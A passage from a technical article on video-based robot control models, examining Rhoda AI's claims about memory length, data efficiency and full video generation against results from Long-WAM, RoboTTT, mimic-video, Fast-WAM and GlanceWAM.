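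More history can also make a robot perform worse. When Jiang and colleagues gave a VLA one past frame as well as the current one, its average score for assembling the toy vehicle fell from 57% to 39.5%. In recordings, the next movement usually resembles the last one, so a policy can learn to continue its last movement and respond too little to the scene. The extra frame helped on another task, raising complete successes from three in 20 to eight in 20.

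In *RM-WAM*, Miao, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of memory without the harm. During training, they vary how much history the model can use while keeping the current image and the correct answer the same. The model learns to estimate when memory improves its prediction, and a gate uses that estimate to control how much memory is let in.

### Long-WAM's context experiment

The most relevant test of Rhoda's design comes from *Long-WAM*, which measured how success changes with history length. The main experiment used RoboCasa GR-1, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a humanoid robot moves several objects one after another. The researchers trained a separate model for each history length, so none was tested with more or less history than it was trained on. They kept the lengths of the predicted video and the action chunk fixed.

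With only the current image, the main model succeeded 63.3% of the time. With 19.2 seconds of history, it succeeded 78.7% of the time.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three starting models: Wan2.2, a bidirectional video generator; LongLive-2.0, a causal one; and LongLive2.0-Robot, which is LongLive-2.0 after further training on robot video and first-person video of people. All three then received the same causal training on robot actions.

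| Starting model | Success with 2.4 s of history | Success with 19.2 s | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 (bidirectional) | 61.7% | 61.6% | −0.1 |
| LongLive-2.0 (causal) | 65.7% | 76.7% | +11.0 |
| LongLive2.0-Robot (causal, with robot video) | 66.3% | 78.7% | +12.4 |

With the bidirectional start, the success rate reached 64.1% with 9.6 seconds of history before falling back. *Long-WAM* describes this as no net gain, though the rate ended 1.6 points above the 60.0% measured with no history. That is only about a tenth of the main model's 15.4-point gain.

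This is good evidence that causal pretraining helps. LongLive-2.0 did almost as well as the robot-trained version, so the extra robot footage can't explain most of the difference. The researchers suggest that a causally pretrained model has already learned to use history and keeps this skill when it learns to produce actions.

The experiment leaves some doubt about which part of the pretraining mattered. LongLive-2.0's training included 16-second videos, and the robot version's included videos up to 30 seconds long, so training on long videos may have helped as much as the causal order. The experiment also doesn't cover training from scratch, so Rhoda might have got a similar benefit by giving an existing generator enough causal training before adding robot actions.

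The useful amount of history depends on the task. On LIBERO-Long, where a policy also has to complete several steps, 2.4 seconds was enough to raise success from 94.5% to a peak of 99.5%. On GR-1, success dropped to 75.2% when the history grew to 38.4 seconds. The researchers attribute this drop to their short recordings, which averaged 12.1 seconds. Where there was no earlier footage, they repeated the first frame, and these repeats made up 80.4% of the history frames at the longest setting.

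By that figure, real footage filled only about 7.5 of the 38.4 seconds on average. The 19.2-second model used the same recordings, so it can't have had more real footage and must also have trained mostly on repeated frames. The drop at 38.4 seconds therefore doesn't establish that this is too much to remember, or that 19.2 seconds, which gave the best result, is ideal.

Longer histories also took longer to process. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, generating an action chunk took 74.6 milliseconds with no history, 107.4 with 2.4 seconds and 341.0 with 19.2 seconds. Each extra second of history added about 14 milliseconds, and at that rate a minute of history would bring the total to roughly 0.9 seconds. A robot that predicts only half a second ahead, as in Wooten's description of the DVA, would run out of movements before the next prediction was ready.

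*Long-WAM* tested different history lengths only in simulation, so the experiment can't show how long the memory can get before the added delay on a real robot outweighs the gain.

### RoboTTT's fixed-size memory

*RoboTTT*, published in July 2026 by NVIDIA and university researchers, keeps the delay constant. Its context reaches 8,000 timesteps, or more than four minutes at 30 steps per second. The researchers started with GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA VLA that doesn't generate video, and added layers that contain a small neural network. This network's settings, called fast weights, keep changing while the robot works.

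A key-value cache stores every pair of key and value. RoboTTT instead trains the small network to produce the value when given the key, and then discards the pair:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖f(kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − vₜ‖²

Here W is the fast weights, f is the small network, and η controls the size of each adjustment. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error.

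Suppose the network multiplies the key by a single weight, which starts at 1. For a key of 2 and a value of 6, it outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. With η at 0.05, one adjustment changes the weight to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, closer to 6. The real network has many more weights and can hold traces of thousands of pairs, although later adjustments may overwrite earlier ones. The memory stays the same size however long the robot has been working.

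Jiang and colleagues tested RoboTTT on three assembly tasks with real robots, giving partial credit for unfinished work. A version pretrained with 1,000 timesteps of context averaged 43.9%, and one pretrained with 8,000 averaged 71.5%, with no sign of the scores levelling off. After further training on one of the tasks, the average reached 79%, compared with 42% for the original VLA. The longest task had ten stages and took about five minutes. RoboTTT completed it in two of ten attempts, and no other policy completed it.

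A long memory also helped when somebody interfered. In one test, a person took the roof off the toy vehicle after the robot had installed it. RoboTTT put it back in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for a rival design with a simpler fixed-size memory, 10 for the original VLA, and 3 for the version with one past frame.

The researchers collected 100 recordings in which a person took over whenever the robot went wrong. Training only on the person's corrections improved the two policies with long memories by 13% on average. The improvement was 33% when the memory also included the robot's mistakes, though the policies were still trained to imitate only the corrections.

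RoboTTT has no video model, so these results weaken the case that a robot needs causal video pretraining to benefit from a long history. They still fit *Long-WAM*'s broader finding that access to old frames isn't enough. In both projects, the models that gained most had learned to use long histories before training on the final tasks. The form of the memory also matters, because the alternative memory design in *RoboTTT* had the same pretraining but didn't improve with longer context.

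### Learning a task from one demonstration

A robot post-trained for a single factory job needs no instruction, because all its training recordings show that job. A robot that can do several tasks has to be told which one to do. Rhoda has done this by putting a video of a person doing the task once into the DVA's long context, ahead of the robot's own camera images. In Rhoda's videos, the robot imitated a person sorting objects and drawing.

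Following a demonstration is a natural use of a model that continues videos. If the video shows a person putting red blocks on the left and blue ones on the right, then a robot in front of a mixed pile, a suitable continuation shows the robot sorting by colour. The inverse dynamics model then translates that clip into robot actions as usual. The video model's weights don't change, so the robot can follow the demonstration only while those frames remain in the context. A ten-second demonstration at ten frames per second would take up 100 frames that could otherwise hold the robot's own history.

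The training data determines how impressive such a result is. A model that has trained on people and robots sorting by many different rules only needs the demonstration to see which rule applies now, while a model that has never trained on sorting has to learn the whole task from one example. Likewise, copying a new drawing is much easier for a robot that has already learned to hold a pen and trace other shapes.

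*RoboTTT* reports a version of this test in which a robot built electrical circuits from snap-together parts, with 80 possible arrangements. The researchers trained the model on 20 of them, using five to 20 videos of people building each one, paired with recordings of the robot building the same circuit. They then showed the robot a single video of a person building an arrangement that wasn't in the training data. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which parts to use. RoboTTT succeeded in six of ten trials, and the rival memory design in none. Although the arrangement was new, the robot had already had plenty of practice with circuits and with following videos of people.

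Other companies are working on the same ability. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model with 30 seconds of video memory. The model averaged 59% success on ten simple tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, according to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*. Brief training on five minutes of data raised the average to 83%, which suggests that a demonstration in the model's context can get a robot started but doesn't yet replace training. Skild AI built its S1 model to take its tasks from video demonstrations instead of language.

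Paxton (2026) explains in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* that an instruction such as "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, whereas a demonstration shows both. But a demonstration also includes details that don't matter, such as which hand the person used, so the model has to work out which details to copy.

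Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda had shown a couple of examples of robots following human demonstrations but was still doing a lot of research on it. He said this ability would matter in a warehouse where new kinds of items arrive every couple of hours, because collecting eight to ten hours of robot data for each kind would take longer than the job itself. He guessed that robots would be able to do new tasks from text or a visual instruction alone in one to two years.

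### Instructions in words

Wooten's plan to have a language model break requests into short instructions for the video model is less developed. He called the breakdown his guess and said the company would "likely" use text-conditioned video, which is generated to fit an instruction.

The plan is realistic. UniPi generated video plans from written instructions in 2023, and *Long-WAM* tests a similar division of labour by connecting its robot model to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training either one further. GPT-6 Astra split each household task into simple instructions and decided how much of each action chunk to carry out. It could also make small corrections to the gripper's movement, so it did somewhat more than Wooten described.

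Across 50 simulated tasks, success rose from 31.4% to 54.4%. On combinations of skills that weren't in the training data, it rose from 6.1% to 35.0%, while GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot by itself reached 20.8%. To check whether more frequent predictions explained the gains, the researchers also ran Long-WAM alone with a new prediction every 15 steps. This produced nearly all of the improvement on single-skill tasks, but success on the new combinations was only 5.0%.

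## Learning factory tasks from ten to twenty hours of robot data

To teach a robot a factory task, people operate it remotely for some hours as it does the work. Rhoda AI then continues training the video model on the footage, a stage called post-training. The company said in its launch release that a new task often takes as little as ten hours of teleoperation data.

### The same exercise with new footage

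Post-training uses the same denoising objective as pretraining, but the clips come from the robot recordings instead of the internet, and the network starts with the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

Internet video mostly shows human hands, so the model has to learn from the robot recordings what this particular arm and gripper look like through these cameras, and how the arm bends when it reaches. It also has to learn the job, including which part the operators pick up first and what they do when a part gets stuck. But it can still use what it had already learned about how objects move, because it is still predicting how a video continues. In its technical post, Rhoda says its robots need little data because it recast robot control as video generation.

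A VLA has to change more, from producing text to producing movements. It often does this through an added network called an action decoder, whose weights start out random. Errors from this untrained network can damage what the rest of the model learned earlier. One way to limit the damage, called knowledge insulation, is to train the image-and-text part to output actions as word-like tokens and train the action decoder separately. A video model also risks losing older knowledge when it trains repeatedly on ten hours of very similar scenes, though the risk is milder.

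An hour of video also gives a network more to fit than an hour of recorded actions. At ten frames per second, ten hours contain 360,000 moments. Recording seven action numbers at each moment gives about 2.5 million numbers, fewer than three colour images of 640 by 480 pixels contain. This comparison overstates video's advantage, because most of the pixels show a table that never moves. Still, the pixels that change show how the box and its contents respond, while the recorded actions cover only the arm.

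### Bearings and containers

In its technical post, Rhoda describes two jobs it has tested for customers. In the first, the robot decants bearings, moving them from their shipping packaging into the factory's containers. Rhoda used 11 hours of robot data for this job and shows an uncut run of an hour and a half. In the second, the robot breaks down containers. This job took 17 hours of data, and the uncut run lasts 160 minutes.

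Both jobs fit Wooten's criteria for early work. He told Koetsier that a first use should have some variability but a limited number of branches, or points where the robot may need to do something different. Packaging crumples and tears differently each time, but the order of the steps hardly changes. He gave unpacking something and recycling all the materials as an example of what a robot can learn from eight to ten hours of data.

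Rhoda didn't identify the component in the launch release's component-processing evaluation, so the task may be the bearing job or a third one. At under two minutes per cycle, a robot that never stopped would complete at least 240 cycles in an eight-hour shift. Rhoda hasn't published how long a person takes.

At that pace, even if only one cycle in 100 needed help, someone would have to walk over to the robot two or three times a shift, and a person looking after ten robots would get a call about every 20 minutes. Wiese, the investor and former Volkswagen executive, says in the release that the challenge "isn't solving it once, it's delivering consistent, reliable output". Without published success rates, the uncut runs are the best public evidence of reliability.

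### What an uninterrupted run can prove

Short robot videos prove little, because a company can film all day and publish the best thirty seconds. An uncut 160-minute run also shows any dropped parts and failed grasps. If nobody intervened, the robot either recovered from any problems or had none serious enough to stop it. A factory can often tolerate a robot that drops a bearing if it picks the bearing up again.

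A simple calculation shows how much reliability a clean run establishes. Suppose the robot needs help at random moments, at an average rate of r times per hour. The probability that it gets through T hours without help is

P(no interventions) = e^(−rT)

A clean run is less likely at a higher rate, and the usual convention is to rule out any rate that gives it less than a 5% chance. Setting that chance, e^(−rT), equal to 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

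| Job | Robot data | Length of uncut run | 95% upper bound on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking and decanting bearings | 11 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 per hour |
| Breaking down containers | 17 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.1 per hour |

The true rates may be far lower. A robot that needed help once a month would very probably produce the same recordings, and the runs are too short to distinguish it from one that needs help every hour. Rhoda would need a clean run of 24 hours to show with the same confidence that a robot needs help less than once per eight-hour shift. In a plant that runs around the clock five days a week, it would need a clean run of 360 hours to show that the robot needs help less than once a week.

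The bound can also be stated per cycle. If each cycle of the bearing job took two minutes, the robot would complete 45 cycles in an hour and a half. Completing all 45 without help is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.4% per cycle.

All of this assumes that Rhoda didn't choose these runs because they were clean. If the robot really needed help once an hour on average, it would still work unaided for an hour and a half 22% of the time, and for 160 minutes 7% of the time. If the team recorded ten runs of each job and published the best one, it would have a 92% chance of getting at least one clean bearing run and a 51% chance of getting at least one clean container run. Rhoda hasn't said how many runs it recorded.

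The formula also treats every hour as equally difficult. Ninety minutes in one afternoon probably covers one delivery of parts under one set of lights. Ninety minutes spread over a month would be a harder test, because the supplier might change the packaging or somebody might bump a camera.

### Ten hours against 10,000

Rhoda's figures for how much robot data a new task needs vary a little. Wooten says eight to ten hours and Singh says roughly ten, while the notes to the RoboPapers episode give "as little as 20 hours of in-domain data", meaning recordings of the task itself. The customer trials used 11 and 17 hours, so ten to twenty hours is a fair summary.

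Wooten puts the figure for VLAs at around 10,000 hours, and Singh spoke of tens of thousands, according to TBPN Digest. Koetsier put the resulting ratio in his episode title as a question, "1000X less training data required?"

If the ratio held, it would affect which jobs are worth automating. Wooten said that staffing one workstation can cost upwards of $200,000 or $300,000 a year in a plant with three shifts. Three eight-hour shifts, five days a week for 50 weeks, come to 6,000 hours. Recording 10,000 hours of teleoperation would therefore take as much labour as staffing the workstation for 20 months, while recording 17 hours would take less than a day's labour.

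But the two numbers measure different things. A company that collects 10,000 hours of robot data usually records many tasks, often on several kinds of robot, to train one general model. It only has to do this once. Rhoda's ten to twenty hours correspond to the separate step of teaching a trained model one more job. Wooten didn't name a VLA that had needed 10,000 hours for a single simple task.

Published tests of that later step use far less data. Li and colleagues compared LingBot-VA with the VLA π0.5 after 50 demonstrations of each task. Generalist's GEN-1.5, which isn't a system like Rhoda's, reached 83% on ten simple tasks after training on five minutes of data. These tests show that a new task doesn't always need thousands of hours of data. They don't show that a VLA could match Rhoda's robots with the same recordings, because the tasks were mostly easier than an hour and a half of continuous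 unpacking.

Wooten reasonably answers that a laboratory demonstration isn't enough. He told Koetsier that large robot datasets had started to work for very specific tasks, but without the reliability that production requires. He regards reliability as a special case of generalisation, because a robot that works every time has to cope with every arrangement of parts it might meet. On this view, the approaches should be compared by how many hours of data each needs to reach the same low failure rate. A VLA that succeeds 80% of the time after an hour of data may need far more to reach 99.9%. Neither side has published how its failure rate changes with hours of data for a factory job.

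It is also unclear whether Rhoda's own total includes the roughly ten hours of data that the inverse dynamics model needs for each type of robot. The launch release describes a single stage of post-training that teaches both the robot's behaviour and the translation from video to action, which suggests one combined total. But the inverse dynamics model can learn from random movements, which suggests a separate set of recordings. The bearing job may therefore have needed as little as about one hour of task recordings, or as much as 21 hours of data in all. This matters less for the second job on the same arm, because Rhoda can reuse the inverse dynamics model.

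The training that came before those hours could matter more. If the video model had already trained on recordings from earlier jobs on the same arm, it would have learned how the arm looks and moves, and the 11 hours would only have had to teach it about bearings. That would be a reasonable approach, and VLA developers hope to benefit from their large datasets in the same way. But 11 hours would then be the data needed to add one more task, and Rhoda would have to include the earlier recordings when comparing its total with a competitor's.

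### A comparison on equal data

*mimic-video*, a paper presented at the RSS robotics conference in 2026, provides the best controlled evidence on whether video pretraining reduces the amount of robot data needed. The team, from the company mimic robotics, ETH Zurich, Microsoft and Berkeley, built two robot models that differed mainly in what they had learned before training on robot data.

The video-based model starts from Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA video generator with 2 billion parameters, and training has two stages:

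1. Post-train the video model on robot video. The team leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation.
2. Freeze the video model and train an action decoder with about 500 million parameters from scratch. The decoder takes numbers from inside the video model while it is predicting the future, and turns them into a run of robot actions.

The other model is a VLA. The team replaced the video generator with PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on images and text, and attached the same kind of decoder. They based it on π0.5 but did not use the large collection of robot data that Physical Intelligence uses to train the original. They then trained both models on equivalent data.

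The claim of ten times better sample efficiency comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The team trained the action decoders on progressively smaller shares of the demonstrations. With a tenth of them, or five per task, *mimic-video* matched the VLA's best success rate with any amount of data. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time. With all the demonstrations, *mimic-video* averaged 93.9% and the VLA 85.9%.

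The tenfold figure covers only the decoder's data. The team had already tuned the video model on robot video, so the whole system didn't learn a task from one demonstration. Part of the saving disappears in a factory because teleoperated recordings include the actions anyway. An hour of robot video takes the same effort to collect whether or not the developer uses those actions.

Robot pretraining can also make up for a lack of video pretraining. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA pretrained on a large robot dataset and then adapted to LIBERO, averaged 96.9%, three points more than *mimic-video*. If a developer already has a large robot dataset, starting from video may help little or not at all, at least on a benchmark as easy as LIBERO. On the harder SIMPLER benchmark, which tests generalisation to new tasks, *mimic-video* averaged 46.9% and the matched VLA 35.4%, though the matched VLA was better at stacking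 blocks.

*mimic-video* needs fewer demonstrations than the VLA but more computing to train. Each training update of its decoder on LIBERO takes 3.8 quadrillion operations, about 70 times the VLA's 55 trillion. It needs about half as many updates, so the total is still about 35 times as large. The developers argue that this is worthwhile in robotics because a company can buy more computing far more easily than it can find expert operators.

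The tests on real robots are closer to factory work. The team used a robot with two arms and 16-joint hands. In one task, the robot moved a package from a table to a moving conveyor belt. In the other, it put a tape measure into a box and moved the box to the belt. The action decoder trained on 1 hour 33 minutes of recordings for the first task and 2 hours 14 minutes for the second.

The testers ran each task 54 times and varied the starting positions systematically. For the package, they used nine places on the table, three angles and both sides facing up. They also tested a smaller policy that had trained only on the task in question, with and without extra cameras on the wrists:

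| Policy | Cameras | Package onto belt | Tape into box, box onto belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mimic-video* | One | 92.6% | 72.2% |
| Single-task policy | One, plus wrist cameras | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| VLA | One | 60.7% | 22.2% |
| Single-task policy | One | 30.0% | 11.0% |

The gap on the harder task is far too large to be luck, and *mimic-video* also beat a policy that had a better view of the hands. Of two models with the same task recordings, the one that had learned from video did much better, which is good support for Rhoda's main idea.

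The VLA moved the package successfully about six times in ten after training on an hour and a half of recordings of that task, without the robot pretraining that π0.5 receives. That isn't good enough for a factory, but the VLA came nowhere near needing 10,000 hours to learn a simple task.

*mimic-video* relied on more data than the short recordings suggest, because the team post-trained its video model on 200 hours of footage from this kind of robot, covering more than the two tasks. The data that *mimic-video* calls "extremely scarce" is only the data the decoder used. With the video model's footage included, the total is more than ten times what Rhoda reports for either customer job. It would be useful to know whether Rhoda's video model also had a stage like this.

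Hours are a poor unit for comparing these datasets. The 1 hour 33 minutes of package recordings contain 512 demonstrations because each lasts about 11 seconds. If a demonstration of Rhoda's bearing job took two minutes, 11 hours would hold about 330. That is fewer than *mimic-video*'s decoder was trained on, though each of Rhoda's demonstrations contained many more steps.

In one experiment in the paper, the team gave the action decoder three kinds of input: predictions from the original video model, predictions from the same model after post-training on robot video, and real video of an expert doing the task. Post-training improved the results. With the expert's video, the robot succeeded almost every time, whether or not the video model had trained on robot footage. The decoder could therefore follow a good plan after little training, and most of the remaining failures came from the video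 model predicting the wrong future or an unconvincing one. If the DVA behaves the same way, Rhoda's task recordings mainly improve its video predictions. VERA had the opposite problem on some tasks, where it generated good clips but translated them into actions inaccurately.

*mimic-video* doesn't test Rhoda's particular choices. Its video model wasn't trained from scratch as a causal model, it takes in only five past frames, and its decoder doesn't wait for a finished clip. Its evidence also falls far short of the marketing. The measured saving is tenfold, but only in simulation and for one part of the data. A robot that failed 28% of the time, as *mimic-video* did with the tape measure, would almost never work for an hour and a half without help unless it could recover by itself. Rhoda's uncut runs suggest much higher reliability, but on different jobs and with five to eleven times as many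 hours of task recordings.

### The arm Rhoda uses now and the robot it is building

The customer trials depended on ordinary industrial hardware. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda surveyed more than 120 machines, starting with humanoids, and found three main problems. Many weren't reliable enough for a factory, where a robot should last three years without burning out a motor every week. Almost none had the safety certification that workplaces require, such as a CE mark in Europe or a UL standard in the United States. And many could lift only about 3 kg, or had an advertised peak of 10 kg that they couldn't sustain.

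Rhoda therefore buys a seven-joint arm that would normally run a stored program. Six joints are enough to put a tool at any position and angle within reach, and the seventh lets the elbow move out of the way while the gripper stays still. The arm has the certification, the strength and a fast enough data connection. But the certification covers only the machine, not whether a learned policy will put the bearing in the right place.

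The main limitation is reach, because an industrial arm usually stands on a fixed platform. Rhoda has therefore started with jobs where the work can be brought to the robot. Wooten said the company planned to ship this hardware to customers for production during 2026.

Rhoda chose wheels for its own humanoid mainly for safety, according to Wooten. Every robot on a factory floor needs an emergency stop, and a robot on legs may fall, possibly onto somebody, when the stop cuts its motors. A wheeled robot can also carry more weight and a bigger battery.

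Singh's requirements include lifting 25 kg continuously through a full working day and running for three years, according to TBPN Digest. He also wants a mechanism whose response to commands an AI model can predict accurately. If an arm has springy parts, the same command moves the gripper a different distance depending on the load. This would be hard for an inverse dynamics model to learn, since a heavy box and a light one can look the same on camera.

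In early September 2026, Singh told Automated (2026), a newsletter from an automation trade association, that the robot could be the first autonomous robot capable of manipulation to be "deployed at scale". Rhoda had not yet officially announced it, and Singh said the company holds back anything that isn't ready to deploy. Rhoda doesn't appear to have named a customer or reported a production deployment since then.

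A new robot will also be another test of the data claim. Its cameras will probably sit in different places and its arms will look different, so the 11 hours of bearing recordings will show the wrong machine. The same applies to customers who use Rhoda's model on arms they already own, such as KUKA arms, which Singh says they will be able to do through an online interface. Those customers may need only the ten hours for the translator if the video model can transfer a job from one arm to another. Otherwise, they will have to record each job again.

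## Does the robot need to generate the future video?

Rhoda says FutureVision fully denoises each predicted clip while the robot works, and that it was the first to do this in real-time closed-loop control. Denoising is usually the slowest part of the cycle, so many other world-action models stop denoising partway or don't generate the clip at all. If their robots perform just as well, Rhoda is using most of its computing time to generate video that the robot doesn't need.

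Rhoda's claim to be first is hard to check because the company hasn't published the number of denoising steps or the time they take. DreamZero, which came out in February 2026, is also a close rival for that claim. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) classes DreamZero among the systems that denoise the future into clean frames for every action chunk. Whether Rhoda was first depends on when its system began to work and on what counts as real time.

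### What a finished clip costs

Each denoising step is one pass through a network. If a model takes K steps to produce its video and its actions, Zhou and colleagues write the computing cost per action chunk as

K × (cost of a video pass) + K × (cost of an action pass)

The video passes take most of the time because the video network is larger and processes far more data. In the tests, the video network had 5 billion parameters, the action network had 1 billion, and K, the number of video passes, was 10. A chunk took 286.9 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 graphics card. With a single video pass it took 74.7 milliseconds, so the other nine passes added about 24 milliseconds each.

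Those passes also limit the size of the model. In a quarter of a second, a developer can run ten passes through one network or a single pass through a network that is nearly ten times slower and can therefore be much larger.

There are four main options. For a robot reaching for a cup, they work like this:

- **Full video.** The model removes all the noise, which leaves a clean clip of the gripper moving to the cup. This is Rhoda's design.
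- **Partly denoised video.** The model removes some of the noise and stops. The action network uses the numbers inside the video network, which already hold a rough forecast of the reach.
- **An occasional future image.** The model generates one image of the scene a few seconds ahead, perhaps with the gripper around the cup, and the robot works toward it over several action chunks.
- **No generated future.** The model learns to predict video in training. On the robot, it processes only the current image, and the action network works from the result.

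### Fast-WAM removes the clip

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) argued for the last option in *Fast-WAM*, which came out in March, the month of Rhoda's launch. They pointed out that video prediction could help a robot during training, by teaching the network how the world moves, and at run time, by guiding the robot's actions. Existing systems did both, so nobody knew which produced the gains.

Fast-WAM starts from the Wan video generator and adds an action network. In training, the model denoises future video and actions together, but a mask hides the future frames from the action network. Since the actions never depend on those frames, the robot can act without generating them. The team also built two versions that do generate future video and one trained without video prediction. All four started from the same model and were trained as similarly as possible.

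| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No generated future (Fast-WAM) | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Video and actions denoised together | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Video first, then actions | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| No generated future and no video training | 93.5% | 83.8% |

The video-first version, which is the closest to FutureVision, took 810 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM, and the two had almost the same success rates. Removing video prediction from training lowered success far more. On a real robot that folded towels, the version trained without it succeeded only 10% of the time, despite 60 hours of demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly for what it teaches the network. That supports Rhoda's use of video as training data, but not its decision to generate a clip several times a second.

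However, the two versions differed more on some tests than the averages suggest. On LIBERO-Long, the video-first version succeeded 97.6% of the time and Fast-WAM 95.2%, a gap of 12 successes in 500 attempts, which is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The gaps were much larger on some individual RoboTwin tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 53.5% for the video-first version, while the video-first version was better at moving a stapler onto a pad, by 87% to 70.5%. The video-first version may have done worse at pressing the stapler because a press hardly shows on video. But LingBot-VA, which also predicts video first, succeeded at pressing it more than 80% of the time, so generating video doesn't necessarily lead to poor results on this task.

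### Disturbed scenes and new tasks

Both benchmarks in that comparison mostly test tasks that the robot has practised. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared the same kinds of model in less familiar conditions. They followed Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings, and changed only whether the action network could use the future frames. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the version that denoised video and actions together scored 97.75% and the version without future frames scored 96.85%, much as Yuan and colleagues had found.

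The gap widened when the researchers disturbed the scenes, for instance by moving the camera or changing the lighting. It also widened when they cut the number of demonstrations. For the hardest tests, they left one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks out of the training data:

| Test | Future fully denoised | No future | One pass over static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
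| 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| 5 demonstrations per task | 91.5% | 78.2% | 92.4% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to Rhoda. The researchers trained the video network on recordings of the new tasks with the actions removed, which is how Rhoda hopes to use video. Only the models that used a predicted future benefited much. The other model's action network had never learned to follow a predicted future, so it presumably could not use what the video network had learned about the new tasks.

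The right-hand column shows that the forecast doesn't have to be a finished video. The researchers stopped a trained model's video network after one to ten denoising passes. In the first pass, the future frames are still pure static, but stopping after it beat the version without a future by 8 to 90 points across four tests. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

Static can guide a robot because the video network has to compute something about what will happen next to estimate how to turn the static into a video of the scene. The action network can use the results of that computation before any picture exists. When the researchers replaced the static with zeros, success on new tasks with video in one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. The video network had learned to work from static, and blank inputs were unlike anything in its original training.

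Zhou and colleagues' final system, Simple-WAM, makes one pass over static instead of generating the future video, and half of its training examples also have pure static as the future. When the camera moved, it succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the version that fully denoises the video. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that an unfamiliar view introduces into the generated future, which Simple-WAM avoids by not generating one. Some of the improvement probably comes from the different training. Still, a bumped camera is a realistic problem in a factory, and generating the full video doesn't seem to protect against it.

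These experiments used a 5-billion-parameter model without large-scale robot pretraining, and Zhou and colleagues say the results may not hold for bigger models or models with such pretraining. π0.5, a VLA that had large-scale robot pretraining and does not generate future video, scored 84.4% in the disturbed scenes, higher than any version in the table.

### One image, three seconds ahead

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) still generates the future, but much less often. The system predicts one compressed image about three seconds ahead and uses it for about four action chunks of 0.8 seconds each. It computes the next image in the background so the arm doesn't have to wait, and each action chunk takes 48 milliseconds to compute on an NVIDIA A100 chip. The action network also receives the time remaining until the predicted moment, because that time shrinks as the robot reuses the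 image.

On the RoboCasa kitchen tasks, GlanceWAM succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a model that was trained on video prediction but used no future image at run time. The image accounts for 7.1 of those 7.8 points, and the rest came from giving the action network input from more layers of the video network. The tests used kitchens and objects that weren't in the training data, so the result also fits the idea that a forecast helps most in unfamiliar scenes.

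To check whether the robot was using the generated image, Wang and colleagues replaced the image's data with zeros in a trained model. Success dropped from 71.5% to 61.6%, lower than for the model that had never had a generated image. Image quality hardly affected success, which was 71.2% with one denoising step and 71.5% with ten, although the ten-step images were visibly sharper.

How far ahead the model predicted mattered more. Predicting an image 1.4 seconds ahead gave 66.3%, while predicting one three seconds ahead gave 71.6%. The researchers argue that a scene barely changes during one short action chunk, so predicting only that far gives the robot little information about where it should end up.

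On real robots, GlanceWAM averaged 79.2% over five tasks with 50 trials each, compared with 48.0% for Fast-WAM. This comparison is less controlled than the one in simulation, because the two systems start from different video models. GlanceWAM also did worse than π0.5 at picking up a 3 cm cube. The model divides its compressed image into pieces, and the cube filled only one or two of them, so the forecast could give only a rough position.

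### Longer tasks

*Long-WAM* tests three versions of its model on the same benchmarks. On LIBERO-Long, the version that predicts video before actions succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the version that predicts no future video succeeded 94.5% of the time. A third version, which denoises video and actions together, probably succeeded 95.8% of the time, as listed in the results table. The paper's text gives 97.8% for LIBERO-Long, but that is the average of this version's scores on all four groups of LIBERO tasks in the table.

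Predicting video first added only 0.5 to 1.5 points on the three groups of shorter LIBERO tasks. This suggests that prediction helps more when a task has several steps, which is consistent with the small gap that Yuan and colleagues found on LIBERO-Long.

But task length can't explain everything. On RoboTwin, predicting video first raised Long-WAM's success rate from 92.0% to 94.4%, whereas it made no real difference in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with a different model on the same benchmark. Long-WAM had causal pretraining on robot video and used 2.4 seconds of camera history, either of which could have made its forecasts more useful.

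Long-WAM's forecast is also far from a finished clip. Its video network stops at a noise level of 0.9, which means one part image to nine parts noise in the blending formula from pretraining. The action network trains on real futures with the same amount of noise, so it learns to work from very little image information. The five-point gain on LIBERO-Long is therefore evidence for predicting the future, but it doesn't show that full video is necessary.

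Predicting the future doesn't have to make a robot slower than Fast-WAM, which skips the forecast. On an RTX 5090, the original Fast-WAM takes 244.1 milliseconds per chunk, more than twice as long as the optimised Long-WAM. A better-optimised Fast-WAM would narrow or reverse that gap, but the comparison shows that careful engineering can save as much time as skipping the forecast.

### When one pass isn't enough

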